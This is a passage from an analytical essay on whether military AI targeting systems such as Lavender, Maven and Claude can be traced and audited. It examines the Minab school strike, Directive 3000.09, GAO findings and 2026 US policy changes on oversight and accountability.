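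By this account, Lavender was trained on data about known militants and then used to find people who resembled them. The signs it used included being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Human Rights Watch, in its 2024 questions and answers on the army's digital tools, describes the method as "positive unlabelled learning", in which engineers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. This makes false alarms hard to count, because an unlabelled person with a high score could be either an unidentified militant or a civilian who behaves like one.

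The officers said that staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and that the army then approved it for general use. If the sample was representative and the checkers were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. The officers also said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The reported rules at the time allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

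The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, which its website praised in November 2023 for producing targets quickly.

Some of what has come out since then fits the officers' account better than the denial. Later in April, the Guardian reported on a 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The colonel described a machine-learning tool that started from known members of a group and found others like them. The colonel said that the army had used it in the 2021 fighting in Gaza and that people made the decisions. The talk doesn't prove that the tool was Lavender or show how officers used it after October 2023, but it is hard to reconcile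 with a flat statement that the army does not try to predict who is a militant.

In December 2024, the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reported that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. The article corroborates part of the April reporting, but not the 90% figure or the 20 seconds, which still come only from unnamed officers.

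Outsiders lack the most basic records. One officer told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers because the engineers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The number of people marked also depended on where commanders set the threshold score. An auditor could check both points from the training set and a dated list of thresholds, without an explanation of anyone's score. The army may well have these records but has not published them.

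Reasons for individual scores might have been more useful here than in the Patriot case. An officer can't check a score of 87 just by looking at it, the way he can check a picture of a truck. If the screen had shown that a man's score came mostly from a second-hand phone, the officer could have asked who had owned it before. But Abraham's sources said that the army did not require them to check why the machine had picked someone, and they could hardly have done so in 20 seconds. A system that showed its reasons would have made little difference unless the army had also slowed the process down.

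On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. Within days the army had published findings and dismissed two officers. It had drone video and had approved the aid convoy's route in advance, and several foreign governments were demanding answers. It has published no comparable account of a strike on someone whom Lavender marked by mistake.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian officials have said at least 175. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base.

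Much about the school strike is known from public evidence. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times investigation from March by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, cites satellite images showing that a fence had separated the building from the neighboring base between 2013 and 2016. Later images show a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. A verified video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the base, and only the United States was using Tomahawks in the war. The school also had its own website, according to Air Force Times. The United States has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars, but as of June it had not officially admitted harming civilians.

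People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told Barnes and colleagues anonymously that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. That agency's target code still labelled the school a military site. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officials and others, who believed that the compound was on a list analysts had compiled over many years and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets.

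Later reports were more critical of both the commanders and the software. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the platform for developing targets contained alerts (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline goes further than the findings, which include AI as one of several causes.

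On this account, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. The department had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Maven had reduced vetting from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

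Palantir, which supplies Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was technically possible, though adding it isn't an admission of fault.

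Reports of Claude's role also conflict. The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Barnes and colleagues write that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. This is plausible because the department holds the classified conversations, but it means that Anthropic, the company best able to examine the model, could not say whether Claude had produced any output for the strike.

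Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. When reporters asked about AI, Central Command declined to comment, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside that command. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, KEYT reports. Lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and nobody is publicly known to have faced consequences.

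At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI, because AI leaves less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, adds that their concern extended beyond weapons that select their own targets. The testimony described a general danger and does not establish what happened in Minab, though it is consistent with the reports of rushed vetting.

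### Stale data and model reasoning

If the press accounts are right, the central mistake was an outdated database entry. If Maven, or a language model within it, ranked the compound highly because the entry listed it as a naval facility, its reasoning would have been sound given the data it had. Even a perfect explanation of the output would have shown only that the compound was listed as a military site, which the officers already believed.

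This looks much more like a failure of process records, although the system used the target database every day rather than in training. The department's principle calls for auditable "data sources", and the database is surely one. An auditable entry would show who last verified it, when, and from which image, and would link to the 2019 note.

The age of the imagery is not a full explanation. The Decoder cites a report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall was up by then, and a 2018 image already showed a playground, so if the figure is correct, even the old images probably showed a school. The outdated part may have been the label, which people kept accepting without checking the images again. The Decoder also says that people had reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

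Model reasoning would matter more if a program had received a current image of the playground and still classified the site as military. No public evidence suggests that this happened. Maven reportedly did not flag the conflicting intelligence, and it is less clear whether model reasoning matters there. If Maven had no function for finding such conflicts, the design documents would show this, and somebody should have told the staff who were counting on it to find them. If it had one that failed, engineers would need to find out why.

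CNN's sources describe alerts that officials ignored, while Bloomberg's describe staff waiting for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true, since an alert that an entry is old is different from a warning that a building is now a school, and the alerts may have appeared in another program. Investigators may have a log of what appeared on each screen and who dismissed it, which would show whether they are.

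An opaque model might have prevented the strike. Albergotti describes computer-vision software that detects changes between satellite images, but reviewers normally requested it only after noticing an anomaly, and it is unclear whether anyone did so here. If the software had marked the new wall, a person could have looked at the wall without knowing how the software detected it. Albergotti's broader claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake is speculative, since a model that relied on the database label would have repeated the mistake faster.

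People have made the same error without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used old maps and misidentified the building as the headquarters of an arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the identification. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Maven's speed may still have made the mistake at Minab more likely, by leaving less time for somebody to question the label.

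### What was missing in each case

The three cases had different gaps:

| Case | How the system was built and what data it used | What happened on the day | Why the software gave its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Tests had revealed the fault, but crews did not know | Investigators often lacked the data to pin down exact causes | The British inquiry could explain the Tornado's classification |
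| Lavender | The army has not published the training data or the sample check | Public accounts describe routines, not the records of particular strikes | Officers reportedly did not have to check |
| Minab | A correction from 2019 reportedly never reached the target database | Accounts of the warnings conflict, and the findings are unpublished | No public evidence shows that a model's output decided the strike |

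None of these disasters has been shown to result from opacity. The Patriot's rules were readable, and its crews still fired on friendly aircraft. Lavender may well have been opaque, but a 10% error rate and a 20-second check would be enough to explain many wrongful deaths even if every score had come with its reasons. In Minab, the old label explains the error even if no neural network was involved.

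The cases also give some support to the argument for readable systems. Investigators could see from the Patriot's logic which criteria had been too broad. If Lavender had been a short list of rules, the officer who worried about civil defence workers could have shown colleagues exactly which rule flagged them.

The three cases also don't show that opacity is harmless, because an opaque model's mistake is hard to recognise unless somebody first establishes that the strike hit the wrong target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. The Patriots shot down friendly aircraft, and the aircraft's own forces noticed within hours that they were missing. The Minab attack killed more than 150 people in a school that had a website, and the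 Associated Press (2026) could reconstruct much of it from video, human rights reports and interviews. A strike on a single truck on a road at the edge of a town would probably get none of that attention.

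## How the Pentagon has applied the principle

The traceability principle can affect what happens to the truck only if someone turns the principle into specific work, such as a test that engineers must run or a record that a vendor must hand over. The department has tried to do this through a plan, a toolkit and its weapons policy. In 2026 it also adopted a strategy that treats some of this work as an obstacle.

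### A plan and a toolkit

The Deputy Secretary's 2021 memorandum grouped the work under six tenets: governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, product development and purchasing, product requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. In June 2022 the department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divides the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigns them to particular offices. According to GAO, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office provides the guidance, while the services and agencies carry it out and must find the people and money themselves. If the Army bought the truck model, for example, it would need to supply someone who knew what an auditor would want to see.

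The pathway presented documentation and testing as a way to speed up adoption, since people hesitate to use a system they don't trust.

In November 2023 the AI office released a Responsible AI Toolkit, a process for checking a project against the principles. A team that followed its "log for traceability" step for the truck model would leave an auditor a record of the risks it had identified and what it had done about them. This is mostly process traceability, and a team short of time could skip the step because the toolkit is voluntary.

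### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The principle has more force when the AI is in a weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five principles, which it reprints in full. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find the targets and point them out.

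The directive also uses the word "explainable", which the principle does not. Designers must use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant ...". This gives some support to the wide reading, on which users must understand how a system reached its result. But the directive requires personnel to be able to explain the technologies and data sources, not each output. An operator who could describe how an image model works, what it learned from and where it tends to fail would arguably meet the requirement without knowing why the model gave one truck a score of 0.93. The word "appropriate" makes the standard flexible again, although here the directive at least ties it to the potential consequences of a mistaken attack.

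The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators and give "transparent feedback on system status". A display could presumably comply by showing that the weapon is searching or has locked on to a target, without showing why the weapon picked that target.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive sets out what these officials must verify, and a programme can hardly satisfy them without producing the matching documents:

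| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that allows for it | Evidence from training, procedures and controls that people can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Results of those tests |
| AI principles | Plans to ensure consistency with them | Confirmation that deployment and use will be consistent |
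| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |
| Changing conditions | No separate item | A system for monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |

This would give an investigator a good deal of process traceability. The row on the principles is the weakest, because the directive contains no test of whether a weapon is traceable. It leaves the department's research and AI chiefs to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. The department had adopted the principles three years earlier but had still not settled what a programme must do to comply.

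A modified weapon needs a new approval only if the changes are substantial enough to take it outside what the officials reviewed. Retraining the model in June might not require one, though engineers would still have to check that the new version's critical safety features worked.

Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive weapons, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles, don't need the senior review. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals and their checklist, but not the directive's separate rules on design and testing. The department has to report waivers to Congress, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, under a provision summarised in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

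Outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviews are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticizes the directive for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining what level is appropriate or who decides. No rule requires a human to approve each attack, as Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that handles the reviews, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), although people often read the phrase that way.

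A more serious gap for targeting is that the directive covers only weapon systems. It applies to a missile that uses the truck model to home in on whatever the model recognises, but probably not to the same model when it draws a yellow box on an analyst's screen in Maven, although the box may lead to the same strike. The department then has to apply the principle to the analyst's work through the general memoranda, the pathway and any terms it writes into the contract.

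### What GAO found

For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 about one AI project each. According to Eisner, the projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

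The answer about requirements matters because a contractor builds what the contract specifies. If the contract for the truck model sets a detection rate but doesn't require logs or test records, the contractor has little reason to supply them, regardless of what the Deputy Secretary wrote in 2021. And if nobody monitors the model's outputs, the department may not learn that the model performs poorly in woodland until a strike goes wrong.

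A survey of ten projects can't show how common these problems are among the 378 the department had counted, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The gaps were found before the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy did not cause them.

The offices meant to help were understaffed or, for a time, inactive. By February 2026 the AI office's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. GAO also found, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), that the council where officials from across the department discuss Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials at four organisations said that collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during that time. In April 2026, nearly four years after the pathway appeared, 29 of its 64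 lines of effort were unfinished.

GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and meeting schedule and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed, but by 22 October it had done neither. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that the 2021 document is "a memo" and not a department instruction. Program managers with tight deadlines may well give it less weight than they would give an instruction.

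### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January does not mention the five principles. Its section "clarifying" Responsible AI bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and requires it to use models free from vendors' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

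GAO describes the earlier concept of Responsible AI as a way to implement the principles and make systems trustworthy. The new section covers what a model may output and how the military may use it. A model could meet both conditions even if nobody had kept its test results.

The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. The principle, the pathway and Directive 3000.09 are department policies, not statutes, so the board could apparently waive parts of any of them. It is unclear how this power fits with the directive's procedure, under which only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review. The board can't waive the law of war or testing that Congress requires by statute.

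The research chief is responsible for setting up this board and, since August 2025, has also overseen the AI office, which previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The chief is therefore above both the staff who promote Responsible AI and the board that can waive its requirements. A specialist who objected to a waiver would have to persuade a superior who has been instructed to remove barriers, though this needn't lead to bad decisions.

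The requirement for human judgment over the use of force is in Directive 3000.09, which the strategy does not mention. The text of the strategy does not remove that requirement, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says it apparently did. But the strategy orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it, which could weaken other requirements over time.

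The most direct threat to traceability may be the schedule for new models. Under the strategy, vendors and the department should be able to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release. By the earlier calculation, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, which is 100 trials a day for 30 days. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 10,000 a day. Automated tests could run that many trials for some tasks, but a knowledgeable person has to grade a language model's reading of an intelligence file. For each new model, engineers have to repeat the trials or show that the old results still apply.

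### The case for speed

The department argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its reasons for hurrying are better than its slogans, since an opponent who finds launchers faster can fire first and kill American troops.

Delaying an update can also harm civilians. Suppose a new version of the truck model cuts the rate of false flags from 2% to 1%, and drones film 10,000 vehicles a month, of which 100 are launchers. The old version would produce about 99 more false flags a month, or nearly 600 over a six-month approval process. Few of those would lead to a strike, but each gives a tired analyst another chance to make a mistake. A slow process would also keep a known fault in use while the fix awaited approval.

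Some of the barriers on the department's list, such as the separate security approval a program may need to run on each network, have little to do with understanding a system. If the Army has already checked the truck model's cybersecurity, the Air Force may gain little from checking it again. The strategy also calls for field experiments with feedback from operators within days, and the department could learn things about a model from these that it would not learn from any laboratory test.

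According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks". The argument for releasing new versions quickly depends on their being better, which the department can't know without testing them. A version that halves false positives overall might double them in woodland. It makes sense to test faster, with more staff and better simulators, but without the test the department would have no evidence that the faster release was worthwhile.

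### What a buyer can learn about a vendor's model

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was already used in Maven. Human Rights Watch reports that the company refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement. Anthropic said current frontier models weren't reliable enough for this. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had introduced the principles in 2020, called the company's limits reasonable and wrote that large language models were not ready for national security settings, particularly fully autonomous weapons.

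The department can fairly reply that a company doesn't know the military situation, can't see classified evidence and isn't accountable for losing a battle. A binding usage policy in effect lets the company veto an operation that elected leaders have judged lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set such limits.

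The phrase "any lawful use" determines whether the department may use the model for a task, but doesn't establish that the model is reliable at it. A weapon can be so unreliable that using it is unlawful, but the law still allows many poor tools. For example, an analyst could lawfully ask an assistant which of 40 trucks look suspicious even if its answers were barely better than chance, as long as somebody took proper precautions before an attack.

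A vendor's usage limits can help the buyer judge a model's reliability. The developer has the weights, the training data and its own test results, and the department usually has less information. When a developer refuses to allow a use because the model is unreliable, the refusal is also a warning, like a load limit in an equipment manual. A contract could remove the company's veto but keep the warning by allowing any lawful use and requiring the company to report how the model performs on each kind of task, its known failures and what changed since the last version. The department could then ignore the company's advice, but there would be a record that it had received it.

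The department already has a legal requirement and a recommendation to build on. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defense act for 2026 requires a standardised framework for assessing the models the department uses and guidelines for buying future ones. GAO recommended in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* that the department and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from buying AI, and all four agreed. If an Army office learned that a vendor's model confuses covered trucks with launchers, an Air Force office could then find out before buying the same model.

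The January strategy's benchmark for models measures "objectivity". That may be worth testing, but a model that answers political questions neutrally can still misread a truck's movements.

### Control and testing in place of tracing

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaces a Biden administration memorandum. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it keeps the earlier language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

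NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines the terms as follows:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives.
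- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, and to take corrective action.

The memorandum doesn't contain the words "traceable", "explainable", "transparent" or "auditable". It doesn't cancel the department's principles, but it requires the department to make its policies consistent with the new text. Tracing may be unnecessary if a model works and people can stop it when it doesn't.

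This argument is persuasive for many of the benefits of reasoning traceability. As London argued about medicines, rigorous testing can be a better guide than an explanation. Engineers can also improve the model without an explanation by adding covered trucks to the training images and testing it again.

But reliability "under given conditions" means little unless somebody has recorded the conditions, so it depends on process traceability.

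Robustness is harder to test because nobody can list every circumstance outside the intended ones. The engineers could try snow, fog and a different camera but never think of tarpaulins. Even a partial explanation of what the model reacts to would help them choose tests.

Controllability may be the most useful of the four, because it includes monitoring outcomes. If the department checked what each struck vehicle had been, it would have the feedback that analysts and commanders now often lack. Corrective action would still depend on finding the cause. For example, if the department found six wrong strikes on trucks in a month and knew from its records that all six trucks stood near trees, the commander could forbid the model's use in woodland and keep using it elsewhere. Without those records, the commander could only stop using the model altogether or accept the errors.

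Control over an AI system, such as an off switch, also can't show a board of inquiry what was on the analyst's screen or why the commander approved a missile strike that hit the wrong truck. NSPM-11's section on accountability makes commanders responsible for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but does not mention explaining a mistaken attack.

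Control and testing can take the place of many explanations, but neither works without records of processes and events. A conscientious programme office that followed NSPM-11 would produce most of what the narrow reading of the principle requires. An office that did the minimum might keep no log, even if its model scored well on tests and had a working off switch.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The main purpose is to stop companies from disabling or degrading a system in wartime. The requirement could also help investigators considerably, because the department should know which version was running on the day of the strike. The department would still have to keep that version after replacing it.

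### The overdue directive and the defense bill

NSPM-11 also gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December, no new version appeared to be public. The update is probably late, since the department published the 2023 version, but it could have issued a new one without releasing it. For now, the 2023 text is the only guide to what the department requires of a weapon.

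The update could substantially change the traceability standard. If it adopts the vocabulary of NSPM-11, the clause on transparent, auditable and explainable technology might disappear. It could also extend the directive to decision-support systems, including the truck model in Maven. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

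The department is preparing to field many more such weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

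Some members of Congress want to put rules for these weapons into law, where no department board could waive them. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defense bill for 2027 to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The version that the Armed Services Committee approved would write the directive's review process into law and specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Weapons would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and let them supervise, intervene and take manual control.

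They would also have to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". This comes closer to requiring reasoning traceability than anything in the principle. For a hand-written program, the record could list the rules that a target met. For a neural network, it is unclear what would count as the logic. A contractor might store the frame, the score, the threshold and the model version, and argue that these are the logic. That would be a good event record, but it would not contain the reason for the selection. If Congress wants more, it will have to define "logic", and a strict definition might rule out using neural networks to select targets.

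The same bill would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on 8 June, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. By early December Congress had enacted neither bill.
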